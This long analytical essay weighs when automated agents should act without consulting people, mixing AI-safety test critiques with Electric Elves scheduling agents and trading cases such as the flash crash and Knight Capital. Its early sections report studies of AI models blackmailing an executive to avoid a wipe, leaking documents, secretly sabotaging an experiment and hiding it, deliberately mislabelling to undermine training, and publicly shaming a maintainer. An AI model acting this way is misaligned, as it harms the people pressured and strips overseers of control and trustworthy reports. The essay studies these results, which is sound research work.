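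Testers could remove these features one at a time. They could postpone the wipe by a day so that Wilson could be reached, or keep the seven minutes and let a board member answer the phone. Experiments that add an escalation channel are a version of the second change. Without such comparisons, critics who blame the deadline for the 96 percent and defenders who say it made no difference are both guessing.

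Some indirect evidence suggests that the deadline was not essential. Anthropic ran another scenario in which a supposed rival company asked the agent for confidential military blueprints. In one version the agent had a guarantee that nobody would shut it down or restrict it, so it had no wipe to prevent. All 16 models still leaked the documents, at rates from 4 to 100 percent. But several models mentioned the shortage of time when they justified blackmail. Grok 3 Beta called blackmail risky and unethical, then cited the "time constraint" as a reason to go ahead. Such remarks are a reason to run the comparison, but they can't replace it, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an answer.

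### Showing that a behaviour exists

Defenders of contrived tests point out that a test can show that a behaviour exists without estimating how often it occurs. Engineers crash cars into concrete blocks at chosen speeds and angles, and people accept these tests even though most journeys do not end in a crash. Similarly, one clear case of blackmail refutes the claim that safety training has made blackmail impossible. Anthropic claimed only that the training of the time did not reliably prevent such behaviour, and said it knew of no real cases.

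This is a good answer to the complaint about options. Anthropic reports that models generally preferred ethical means when these were available, so a test has to block those means to show whether a model has limits it will not cross. The answer is weaker on time pressure and an unreachable board, because it gives no reason to include them unless they are simply the easiest ways to block the ethical means.

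The existence argument also doesn't license anyone to quote 96 percent as though it were a risk. If agents carry out *N* tasks, a share *p* of the tasks produces the dangerous conditions, and the agent does harm in a share *r* of those, then

$$\text{expected harmful cases} = N \times p \times r$$

The test estimates *r* only for its own wording. It provides no information about *p*, which has to be estimated from surveys of real deployments.

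A test result of zero needs the same caution. If a model blackmails no one in 100 samples, its true rate in that scenario could still be as high as 3 percent (at 95 percent confidence), and its rate in a slightly different scenario could be higher.

### Rare conditions and many deployments

A small *p* can still matter if *N* is very large. As a hypothetical example, suppose agents carry out ten million tasks a day and one in a million puts an agent in conditions like those of the test. Of the ten such situations a day, nearly all would end in harm at a rate of 96 percent, while a rate of 1 percent would produce about one harmful case every ten days. Anthropic makes the same argument without numbers, saying that its exact scenarios are unlikely to occur but that the chance of something similar grows as companies deploy more agents.

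This reply works best against the complaints about time and reachability. Managers take long flights and people schedule changes for the end of the day, and across millions of tasks the two will sometimes coincide. But the blackmail scenario also requires a motive, a damaging secret, and the failure of every honest route. If time, reachability and options each failed independently in one task out of a hundred, all three would fail together in one out of a million, before counting the secret. These failures probably aren't independent, since an emergency at night tends to leave less time, fewer people to reach and worse options. The true figure could therefore be well above one in a million, or well below it if damaging secrets seldom turn up at the right moment.

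Records of real incidents can't yet settle the question. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched posts on the social network X for screenshots and shared transcripts of AI systems that misled people or worked against their wishes. They counted 698 separate incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. A language model scored the evidence in each post out of nine, and 516 of the incidents received a five, the lowest score that qualified. The monthly count rose almost fivefold, while the number of posts that passed a first, looser screening rose 1.7-fold, so it is less likely that people were just discussing the subject more. But nobody knows how many tasks agents carried out in those months, so the rate of incidents can't be calculated, and wider use of agents could account for some of the rise.

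The incident with the highest score resembles the blackmail scenario. An agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post shaming him. Its owner later released its instructions, which had not called for this. So an agent outside the laboratory put personal pressure on somebody who stood in its way. But Shambaugh was reachable and had already given his answer, and neither Shaffer Shane and colleagues nor Lynch and colleagues mention any deadline. The case supports the claim that such behaviour exists, and it suggests that an agent can behave this way without being cut off from people.

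### More realistic scenarios

Since 2025, researchers have built better simulations to try to answer the criticism that such tests are artificial. Lynch and colleagues placed 2026 models from six developers in simulated workplaces with files, chat channels and coworkers, and often left the models free to refuse or raise concerns with someone.

In one scenario, an AI company's research agent objects to an experiment that would remove certain internal representations from another model. The project lead replies that the decision is final and restricts where the agent may post. The experiment will start at 22:00, so there is a deadline here too, but the agent has asked and received an answer, and it can openly refuse to take part. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of those it hid what it had done. The other eleven models all sometimes interfered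 and told the team, but only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, and it did so once.

In another experiment, Claude models were asked to label whether a second model had followed its operator's instructions, knowing that an honest "no" would help train future models out of refusing unethical requests. Several gave the wrong label in 4 to 27 percent of calls even with an explicit option to decline, so the lack of an acceptable option could not excuse them.

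These results address the complaints about whether people could be reached and what options the models had fairly well, because models worked against the people in charge even when those people had replied or when declining was easy. Some doubts about realism remain. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. Lynch and colleagues also deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so they warn against using the rates to rank models.

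Greater realism might not lower the rates. In 2025, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether it was in a test before it acted. The model resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the samples where it called the situation real and in 6.5 percent of those where it called it a test. If the model's statements about its situation can be trusted, this is evidence against the idea that models misbehave only because they are playing along with an obvious fiction.

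These variants do little to address the complaint about time. They show that agents can do harm when people are available, but not how an agent behaves when it must act within seconds and nobody can answer that quickly. A test of that would take its deadline from the equipment or the market, make inaction harm somebody other than the agent, and include at least one action that a competent person would approve of. Ruling out questions in such a test would not be artificial, because nobody could answer them in time in the real system either.

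## The view that time can be bought and questions asked beforehand

Even when a deadline comes from the equipment rather than a test's script, an agent may have options besides asking first or acting alone. In the vaccine store, it could switch on the backup battery, then phone the pharmacist. Or the pharmacist may have answered the question in a briefing last month. People who take this view want designers to look for ways to buy time and to ask questions beforehand before concluding that an agent has to act without asking.

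The idea is older than language models. Researchers at the University of Southern California worked it out in detail around 2000, after their own software agents cancelled meetings that should have gone ahead.

### The five-minute limit in Electric Elves

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe Electric Elves, a system that gave each member of their research group a software agent named Friday. Friday rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user to give talks. Its hardest task was to decide whether the user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew better than Friday, but might not see Friday's question while colleagues waited in the meeting room.

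In the first version, Friday learned two sets of branching rules from its user's past choices, one to pick an action and the other to determine whether to take it alone or leave the decision to the user. When the rules left the decision to the user, Friday waited indefinitely, which kept everyone in the room waiting too. The researchers then changed Friday to act on its own if the user hadn't replied within five minutes.

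This helped at first, but the system failed badly once it ran around the clock. Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples, and after a time-out it volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give. Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. A Friday also postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, because it was correctly applying a rule it had learned.

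The time limit ensured that a decision was always made, but when it expired, Friday made the very decisions that its rules had assigned to the user as the better decision-maker. According to Scerri and colleagues, a fixed limit works well when the agent's decisions are about as good as the user's and very badly when the user's are ten times better. They also point out that Friday could have postponed the research meeting, with little inconvenience, to give its user longer to reply.

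### Transfer-of-control strategies

Their remedy was to have the agent plan a sequence of steps, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. H means the human controls the decision, and A means the agent decides. H(5)A therefore means "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then decide yourself". D stands for a disruptive action that gains time, such as telling the other attendees that the meeting will start 15 minutes late. An agent following HDHA asks the human, gains time if nobody answers, leaves the question with the human for longer, and finally decides alone.

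To compare strategies, the agent needs estimates of four things:

- the expected quality of a decision by the human or the agent at time *t*, written *EQ*<sub>H</sub>(*t*) and *EQ*<sub>A</sub>(*t*), which reflects both how often each would be wrong and how much the mistakes would cost
- the probability density *P*(*t*) of a human reply at time *t*
- the cost *W*(*t*) of leaving the decision open until time *t*, which rises up to a deadline and then stays level
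- the price of D and the amount of time it buys.

If the agent asks at time 0 and takes the decision back at time *T*, the expected utility is

$$EU_{HA} = \int_0^T P(t)\,[EQ_H(t) - W(t)]\,dt \;+\; [EQ_A(T) - W(T)]\int_T^\infty P(t)\,dt$$

The part up to *T* covers the cases where the human replies in time. The rest is the probability of no reply by *T*, multiplied by the value of the agent deciding late. Acting at once is worth *EQ*<sub>A</sub>(0) − *W*(0), so the agent should ask only if some waiting time makes the longer expression exceed that value.

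Now suppose the agent takes action D at time *s*, pays a price *k* and gains *v* minutes. From then on, waiting costs build up as though it were *v* minutes earlier. A decision at time *t* therefore carries a total cost of

$$W(s) + [W(t-v) - W(s-v)] + k$$

This helps only if waiting did less harm earlier on. Postponing a three o'clock meeting at three o'clock helps because an open question does little harm before people arrive and a lot once they are sitting in the room. If every minute of waiting did the same harm, the bracket would equal *W*(*t*) − *W*(*s*) and the agent would incur *k* for no benefit. A holding action would then have to slow the harm itself, as the battery does.

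Scerri and colleagues derive general rules from the model. An agent should eventually take the decision back if waiting longer is likely to do more harm than the human's better judgement would do good. Buying time is most valuable when the chance of a reply is moderate, since extra time makes no difference if the person answers immediately or never answers. The best number of D actions depends on the situation.

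The researchers also generated random teams of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers and computed the best strategy for each team. In 70 percent of cases, the best strategy involved transferring control more than once. If the harm from waiting grew slowly, it was usually best to hand the decision to the most capable member and wait. If the harm grew fast, it was usually best to ask briefly and then take the decision back. Long sequences that bought time were common only between these two extremes, so even in this model, buying time suits a limited range of problems.

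### A worked example

A simplified version of the calculation, with invented numbers, shows when a holding action is worth its price. Assume that human reply times follow an exponential distribution with rate *λ*, which makes the mean reply time 1/*λ*. The human's answer is better than the agent's own decision by Δ*Q*, each minute of delay costs *c*, and the agent waits at most *τ* minutes before it acts alone. A reply arrives in time with probability 1 − e<sup>−*λτ*</sup>, and the average wait is that probability divided by *λ*. Compared with acting at once, asking gains

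$$(1 - e^{-\lambda\tau}) \times \left(\Delta Q - \frac{c}{\lambda}\right)$$

Let Δ*Q* be 20, the mean reply time 10 minutes and the limit 5 minutes.

| Situation | Delay cost per minute | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent, no holding action | 4 | −7.9 |
| Less urgent, no holding action | 1 | +3.9 |
| Urgent, with a holding action | 0.5 | +5.9, minus the price of the holding action |

In the urgent case, the agent should act at once unless it can slow the harm. If a holding action cuts the loss from delay from 4 to 0.5, the agent should take it and ask, as long as the holding action itself causes a loss of less than 5.9. The holding action is worth 5.9, not the 13.8 difference between +5.9 and −7.9, because a sensible agent without one would have acted at once and lost nothing.

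Asking is worthwhile exactly when Δ*Q* exceeds *c*/*λ*, the loss from waiting for an average reply. Shortening the time limit doesn't change that, and asking in the urgent case still loses 1.9 with a one-minute limit. If asking is worthwhile, the agent should wait as long as it takes. In the less urgent case, removing the limit raises the gain from 3.9 to 10. Scerri and colleagues likewise show that an agent should leave the decision with the human indefinitely if the chance of a reply stays constant and the losses from waiting don't accelerate.

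Real people don't reply at a constant rate, because some of them are asleep or have lost their phone. The longer the silence lasts, the more likely it is that no answer will come. In the less urgent case, the best time to give up is when half of the requests still open will never be answered. That is after about 29 minutes if 5 percent of all requests never get an answer, and after about 14 minutes if 20 percent never do. A time limit therefore helps when people are absent or when the harm from delay accelerates, but it does little when people are merely slow.

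A holding action can make a large difference when the window is close to the time people need. On the reliability curve for nuclear control rooms, doubling the 79-second window would cut the miss rate on an unfamiliar problem from 12.6 to 1.9 percent.

Δ*Q* is probably the hardest number to obtain. A designer can time replies and estimate the loss from delay, but researchers have only recently begun to measure how much an answer improves a language-model agent's work.

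### How the second version performed

For the second version of Friday, Scerri and colleagues expressed their model as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the likely results with their values, so that a computer can calculate the best action in every situation. Each meeting had about 2,800 situations, which differed in details such as the time, the user's location and the number of earlier postponements. The researchers set the penalty for a fourth postponement high enough to rule it out.

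Ten people used the system between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of these changes on its own. The agents never repeated the serious mistakes of the first version. Their remaining errors were typically small, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary.

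Users answered after about five minutes when the question appeared on their workstation and after about an hour when it went to a handheld device. With these averages, the researchers calculated the expected utility of several strategies:

| Meeting and user's location | Act at once | Ask, then act | Ask, buy time, then act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
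| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user in the office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

Asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277 in the most favourable of these cases and far worse in the others, because the model assumes that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially. Nearly all the benefit in the table comes from asking and having a fallback. Buying time adds almost nothing when the user is in the office and does harm when the user is away. This is weaker support than one might expect from a paper in which buying time plays such a large part.

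The deployed agents nevertheless often postponed a meeting before asking anyone. As time passed, Friday could see whether its user was walking towards the meeting room, which the simple equations don't account for. A holding action can be useful even if nobody replies, because the agent may learn the answer itself.

The researchers then varied the penalty for postponing a meeting and counted the situations in which Friday would ask its user. It asked most often when the penalty was moderate. When the penalty was very low, a wrong postponement did little damage, so Friday could postpone without asking. When it was very high, Friday could confidently rule out postponing. In between, the right choice was less clear, and Friday needed the user's input. This finding suggests that an agent with a nearly harmless way to delay may use it constantly and ask nobody, rather than use the extra time to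 consult people. However, the count gives rare and common situations equal weight and comes from a single scheduling program.

The deployment provides encouraging but limited evidence. The users belonged to the research group, the researchers judged the mistakes themselves, and the worst outcome was a cancelled meeting. The model also assumed that a user who replied was right. Some people began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday classed them as late and postponed the meeting. The retrospective *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) lists privacy and social norms alongside adjustable autonomy among the project's main lessons.

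In *RIAACT*, Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008) extended the approach to decisions with much shorter deadlines and to people who can be wrong. Their example is a fire commander who divides six fire engines among burning buildings. The commander needs about three seconds to decide, and the agents need about half a second. Under the best policy, the agents pass the decision to the commander if at least 3.9 seconds remain, and take it back if the commander still hasn't decided with 3.6 seconds left. If the commander disagrees with the agents' decision, the two sides should try to resolve the dispute only if at least 14.8 seconds remain, since resolving it takes nine seconds on average.

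In a disaster simulator, agents that disputed the commander's doubtful orders when time allowed saved more buildings than agents that always accepted or always rejected them. The advantage shrank as disputes took longer to settle. The commander was also a program, and the agents knew how long it tended to take to reply. So the method can work for deadlines of a few seconds, but only if someone has measured the reply times, which is difficult for emergencies that happen once a year.

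### Questions that wait while work goes on

Advice for builders of language-model agents sometimes leaves out time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has an agent turn to a person if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. For long tasks, it suggests that the agent pause, notify the person by email or chat, and resume after approval. In the notation of Scerri and colleagues, this is H without a time limit, the strategy that scored −277. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages from agents to people, lets an agent continue, halt or request a human. The agent requests a human when its confidence is low, when an action is irreversible, or when it is stuck in a loop or has used up its allotted steps.

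None of these conditions depends on how quickly the person will reply or how much harm the delay will do, so an agent that followed them would treat a bulk email and a refrigerator full of warming vaccines the same way.

An agent can also keep working while it waits for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only now and then and answers one question at a time. In the running example, each agent handles a purchase for the same manager and doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time. It can search old orders for the answer, ask the manager, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as calculating what each supplier would charge. After asking, it can still search or work, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first.

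Wang and colleagues prove that an agent can have more reason to ask when it has other work to do. An agent with no other work wastes time waiting for an answer, so it should often search the old orders first, whereas one with other work should often ask at once and carry on until the manager answers. In one of their numerical examples, a single extra unit of work raises the probability that the manager has to answer from 50 to 75 percent. In the same example, allowing agents to withdraw questions also raises it from 50 to 75 percent, but slightly lowers the total expected cost, from 3.60 to 3.55. An agent that asks more questions is therefore not necessarily making worse use of the manager.

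When several agents share a manager, one agent's question can delay answers to the others. Suppose two agents can only wait, the manager is available half the time, and each period of delay on the less urgent task carries a penalty of 1. If the manager answers the urgent question first, the other agent waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the manager adds a penalty of 2. Wang and colleagues calculate this added penalty for each pair of agents and use it to decide which agents should ask and which the manager should answer. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, their method's penalty was on average within 0.07 percent of the lowest possible. It was 18 to 31 percent lower than the penalties under three simple rules, one of which was always to ask.

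In another test, a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, did the purchasing work and a script played the manager. When searching was expensive and the manager was available a quarter of the time, the method saved an average of 11 percent compared with a policy that ignored the other agents' needs. That average comes from only ten sets of tasks, and the savings varied widely between them. When searching was expensive but the manager was always available, the method saved nothing.

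The model doesn't describe time-critical decisions directly. Its agents never act on a guess, and the penalty for an unfinished task grows each period until an answer arrives. An answer never comes too late to be useful, so the agents need no default action. The model supports asking early and working in the meantime, which suits purchasing and programming. An agent running out of time to decide still needs the final A.

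It does, however, correct the earlier model's assumption that a person's reply time doesn't depend on how many other agents are asking. Scerri and colleagues had already noted that giving one user many decisions makes a prompt answer to any of them less likely. Emergencies tend to produce many questions at once. If a power cut warms ten vaccine stores and one pharmacist spends ten minutes on each in turn, the last agent waits 100 minutes. In the worked example, a holding action that cut the delay cost to 0.5 per minute would still leave a waiting cost of 50, for an answer worth 20.

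### Holding actions that do lasting harm

An agent that takes a holding action is still acting without asking. It makes a provisional decision instead of a final one, in the hope that a mistake will do less harm. The conditions that justify a take-off computer also apply here, since somebody has to choose the holding action in advance and check how often it goes wrong. This is easier than checking everything an agent might do, because the list of holding actions can be very short.

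Some decisions allow no holding action. When an engine fails close to V1, the pilot must immediately abort the takeoff or continue it. In other cases, a step that looks temporary does permanent damage. Moving vaccines into a freezer stops them from getting warmer, but freezing ruins some of them. A payment hold can make a buyer lose a house, a trading halt can trap people in a losing position, and isolating a computer stops any work that depends on it.

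The expected loss from a holding action should include such harm. In the worked example, holding is worthwhile only if its expected loss is no more than 5.9. If holding has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000, its expected loss is at least 10, and the agent would do better to act at once. An agent that considers only the usual loss from holding would choose wrongly every time, and 99 times in 100 nothing would happen to reveal the error.

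Repetition can also make a minor holding action harmful. Each of Friday's 50 postponements lasted only five minutes, but Scerri and colleagues observe that every further delay annoys people more than the last. An agent that considers each hold separately will miss this growing annoyance. Scerri and colleagues' second version tended to choose one long postponement over many short ones.

Stopping is a common holding action for machines that move. United Nations Regulation No. 157 (2020), in force since January 2021, requires cars that keep their lane automatically to be able to stop if the driver doesn't respond properly to a request to take over. Stopping is usually safer than driving on with nobody in charge, but a stationary car on a busy road endangers people, including other drivers who never agreed to the risk.

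Extra time also helps only if the person can use it. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, discusses an air crash that killed 228 people after the crew lost track of the situation, although the automation had worked as designed. Paul Scharre, a researcher on military technology, told the site that it was unreasonable to expect someone to do nothing 99 percent of the time "and then leap in". A designer who gives an operator an extra minute has to consider whether that is long enough to understand the problem.

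### What a briefing can settle

A briefing avoids the wait for a reply, because the person answers before the event. Electric Elves had a simple version, a form on which users could forbid or require certain actions or situations. Some barred Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others told it that if they were in their office when a meeting was due to start, it should always ask them, because they knew they would answer.

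Scerri and colleagues measured how much these instructions narrowed an agent's choices. They combined all users' instructions, ten different ones in total, and applied them to a single agent. These ruled out 1,180 of 2,760 situations and reduced the average number of permitted actions in the rest from 3.3 to 2.5. The agent still had a great many possible strategies. No single user was able or willing to supply as many as ten instructions, so the researchers didn't expect anyone to specify a complete strategy by hand. People are unlikely to write complete instructions for a network intrusion if they can't do so for a meeting.

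Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives a similar reason for not relying on rules alone, which is that they "often fail to anticipate every situation" and can lead to bad results when a model follows them rigidly. In one example, a business tells Claude to respond only in formal English, and a message then arrives in French. The business may have cared about formality and forgotten about other languages, or it may really have wanted English. Anthropic wants Claude to consider what the business would most plausibly want, and if that remains unclear, Claude might answer formally in both languages.

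Replying in both languages works because a second reply takes almost no effort, but an agent with one spare refrigerator and two batches of vaccine can't satisfy both readings of an instruction. In that case, a ranking such as "children's vaccines first" is more useful than a list of permitted moves, since it still applies if the refrigerators fail in an unexpected order. Even a good ranking can go out of date, as a permission can. The pharmacist allowed the agent to use any refrigerator on the ground floor before one of them broke down yesterday.

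Briefings and holding actions partly cover each other's gaps. A briefing deals with the cases somebody foresaw, and a holding action gives people time to think about the others. But nobody will have checked that the holding action is safe in a case nobody foresaw. For example, a battery that has always kept the vaccines cold may not help if the thermostat is faulty.

The agent can find some of the gaps itself while there is still time to ask. The software in Electric Elves worked backwards from each forbidden situation to the actions that might lead there. It could detect contradictions in a user's instructions and notify the user before the problem arose. For the vaccine store, a similar check might show ahead of time that the pharmacist has ruled out every refrigerator large enough for the whole stock. The Electric Elves check was possible because Friday's world had only 2,800 situations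 per meeting, and the software could go through all of them. A language-model agent with access to email, files and a web browser has no complete list of situations to check. It can still think of likely failures and ask about those, but it can't show that it has asked about all of them.

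## Automated trading and payment fraud

Some trading decisions must be made within a few millionths of a second, and a bank must accept or refuse a card payment while the customer stands at the till. Firms automated both kinds of decision long before language models existed. But the same firms also make decisions that can wait for minutes or days, and many of the shortest deadlines come from rules that somebody could change, so finance supports the view that acting without asking is ordinary less strongly than it first seems to.

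### How a latency race works

A stock exchange keeps a list of current offers to buy and sell each share, called the order book. Market makers are firms that keep offers on both sides of the book and earn the difference between the two prices. Suppose a market maker in London is offering to sell a share at £10.00 when the price of a related futures contract jumps in Chicago. The share is now worth £10.01, and every firm with a fast data connection can work that out, so a race begins:

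1. Rival firms' programs receive the new futures price and send orders to buy at £10.00. Most of these are immediate-or-cancel orders, which the exchange either fills at once or discards.
2. The market maker's program receives the same price and sends a message withdrawing the offer.
3. The exchange's computers put all the messages in a queue and process them one at a time.
4. If a buy order comes first, its sender gets the share for a penny less than it is worth, the other buyers get nothing, and the exchange tells the market maker that it is too late to cancel. If the withdrawal comes first, all the buyers miss out.

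Economists call this latency arbitrage, where "latency" means the machines' delay, not a person's. It is hard to study because ordinary market data record only the winner. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) solved this problem in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* by using the messages that failed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority required the London Stock Exchange to hand over all its message traffic for the 350 largest listed companies, which came to 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

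They counted a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price at the same time, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. Two messages counted as simultaneous if the second came too soon to be a reaction to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) to process a message and send out the result, and the fastest firms needed at least 29 microseconds more to respond. If the second message arrived less than about 179 microseconds after the first, its sender must have been responding to the same news as the first sender.

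| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per FTSE 100 share per day | 537, or about one a minute |
| Winner's lead over the first loser | most often 5 to 10 microseconds; median 46 |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume that takes place in races | 22% |
| Total time an average FTSE 100 share spends in races | 0.043 seconds a day |
| Average value of winning | about £2 |

In about 4 percent of races, the first loser's message reached the exchange before the winner's, but small random delays inside the exchange reversed the order. Six firms won 82 percent of the races.

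The fastest trading programs in the 2015 data could have reacted more than 8,000 times in the quarter of a second that a person takes to press a button when a light comes on. More recently, *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026) measured a program that receives price data from a Chicago futures exchange and found that it could update its copy of the order book in about one microsecond.

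### Why the racing program has nothing to ask

In a latency race, a human answer would certainly come too late, but it isn't clear what question a human would need to answer. The news is public, the goal is to make money or avoid losing it, and the program can only buy, withdraw or do nothing. People have already decided how far the futures price must move to trigger a response and how much money the program may risk.

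Firms can also measure how often the program is wrong. Aquilina and colleagues found that about 20 percent of races would have lost money for the winner, judged by the price one second later. Since even a race at the 90th percentile is worth only about £7, a firm can accept many small mistakes and adjust the program when the losses add up. The same conditions justified letting a computer abort a take-off.

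The racing program is fixed automation, and a language model couldn't replace it because a model takes far longer than ten microseconds to produce one word. Latency races, like the emergency brake, are therefore weak evidence about language-model agents.

### Removing the race with batch auctions

The race exists because the exchange processes messages one at a time in order of arrival, so a firm that is ten microseconds faster takes the whole prize. Budish and two other economists proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange would collect orders for a short interval, treat them as simultaneous and match them at a single price. In the London example, the rival firms would have to outbid each other for the £10.00 share, which would push its price towards £10.01. The market maker would also have until the end of the interval to withdraw the offer.

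Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would reduce investors' cost of trading, measured by the gap between buying and selling prices, by 17 percent. Extrapolating from London, they estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets. The loss on a single trade is about 0.005 percent of its value, too little to matter to a household saving for retirement.

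Batch auctions also have a drawback. In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a survey of trading rules, Aldridge (2026) points out that news takes longer to reach prices because no new price can form between auctions. In 2020, the Taiwan Stock Exchange switched to continuous trading after years of using batch auctions. Trading became easier and prices more accurate for small and medium-sized companies, with little change in accuracy for large ones. However, faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more. Aldridge also ranks batch auctions below ordinary exchanges for traders' overall welfare, but that ranking comes from her own simulation.

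Taiwan's stock market held auctions 25 seconds apart in 2010 and 5 seconds apart by 2014. At 25 seconds, a trader watching a screen could have responded to some news before the next auction, so a large stock market can run at close to human speed. Most proposals for such auctions involve much shorter intervals, which would remove one reason for haste but still leave no time to consult a person.

The deadline in a latency race is therefore a human choice, like the 5 p.m. wipe in Anthropic's blackmail scenario. But a trading firm can't slow down an exchange, so the deadline is fixed for the firm and its programs.

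### Trading decisions that can wait

Most trading decisions do not depend on acting faster than other traders. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates financial supervision in the EU, lists many other decisions that algorithms make, such as when to rebalance a portfolio or how to split a large order into smaller ones. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) also describes firms in which a trader may have to authorise an algorithm's orders before they go to the exchange. Some firms evidently have time for a person to approve orders that an algorithm generates.

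Suppose a fund's model recommends buying a share that it predicts will gain 2 percent over the next month, and the share's price typically moves by 1.5 percent in an 8.5-hour trading day. If price changes are random from one minute to the next, the typical movement grows with the square root of time, so it is roughly 0.07 percent in one minute and 0.2 percent in ten. The movement is as likely to help the fund as to hurt it, so waiting ten minutes for the manager's answer costs very little on average. Waiting becomes expensive only if other traders are acting on the same information and will trade first.

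A language-model trading agent would mostly make these slower decisions. If a test gives a simulated trading agent several minutes to decide but forbids it to ask anyone, market speed doesn't explain the restriction.

### The five-second pause in the flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. One firm had been using an algorithm to sell E-Minis, futures whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies. It intended to sell 75,000 contracts and had sold about 35,000 of them, worth some $1.9 billion, by 2:45 p.m., according to the official report as quoted by Mother Jones (2010). The firm had told the algorithm to sell in proportion to trading volume, without regard to price or time. These instructions had a serious gap, because trading volume rises in a panic and the algorithm then sells faster.

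At 2:45:28 the price fell by 12.75 points, more than one percent, in about half a second. Terrence Duffy (2010), chairman of CME Group, the futures exchange's operator, told the Senate that this triggered an automatic five-second pause in trading. The pause is meant to interrupt a chain reaction of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically if the price drops to a chosen level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. During the pause, the exchange accepts new orders that it can match against the waiting stop-loss orders, according to FIA, a futures industry trade body.

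When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices stabilised and began to recover. CME Group (2010) credits the pause, which let traders enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange is praising its own mechanism, and one recovery can't prove that the pause caused it. But a joint advisory committee to the US regulators also concluded that the pause had worked well, according to *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an article from the futures news service FOW.

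The exchange had chosen the pause in advance as a holding action. It lasted five seconds, ten times as long as the fall that triggered it. That is still too short to get most questions answered. A trader already looking at the screen might cancel an order in that time, but could hardly explain the situation to a manager and get a reply. Giving programs and attentive traders time to react was apparently enough.

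The five-second pause in futures trading didn't solve everything. The seller's algorithm kept running until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, so the firm left it selling into a rising market for nearly six minutes after the pause. A second crisis began at about the same time in individual company shares, which the pause did not cover. The advisory committee also warned that five seconds might be too short if important news broke, presumably because people would have to understand the news as well as cancel orders.

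### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a fault that its staff had 45 minutes to stop. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, penalised the firm and set out what had happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the fault to an incomplete installation. In the days before, a technician installing new software had missed one of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market, and no second person checked the work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight had also moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect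 when an order was complete, and had never retested Power Peg.

When customers' orders arrived with the flag set, the eighth server began buying and selling and didn't stop when the orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system had registered this but did not pass it on. The faulty function turned 212 small customer orders into about 4 million trades, at a rate of nearly 1,500 a second.

Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Soon after the opening, senior employees saw a huge position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool raised no alarm, didn't display the account's $2 million limit, and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also combined trades from several sources, so the employees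 couldn't quickly tell what was causing the problem.

The technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked. This activated Power Peg on those servers too and increased the losses.

Forty-five minutes is much longer than the response times in the nuclear control-room studies. Knight's staff noticed the problem early, but they took too long to understand it and acted on a wrong diagnosis. Response-time curves leave out this kind of failure. Disconnecting the servers would have stopped the trading and limited the damage whatever the cause, but Knight had no procedure for when technicians should do this, and trading continued by default while they investigated.

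If the losses had grown evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have reduced them to about $50 million. One of Knight's trading groups already had a control that automatically shut down some of its strategies when losses passed a limit, but Knight hadn't added a similar control to the system that failed.

Knight's case weakens the common reassurance that a person is watching an automated system and can step in. Several people were watching Knight's system and had the power to stop it, but they had no safe default to follow while they worked out what was going on. A rule to disconnect first would have helped them more than extra time.

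### What traders must settle in advance

American law already required such safeguards when Knight failed. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with an abnormal price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate less than five months before the collapse, but its wording was defective.

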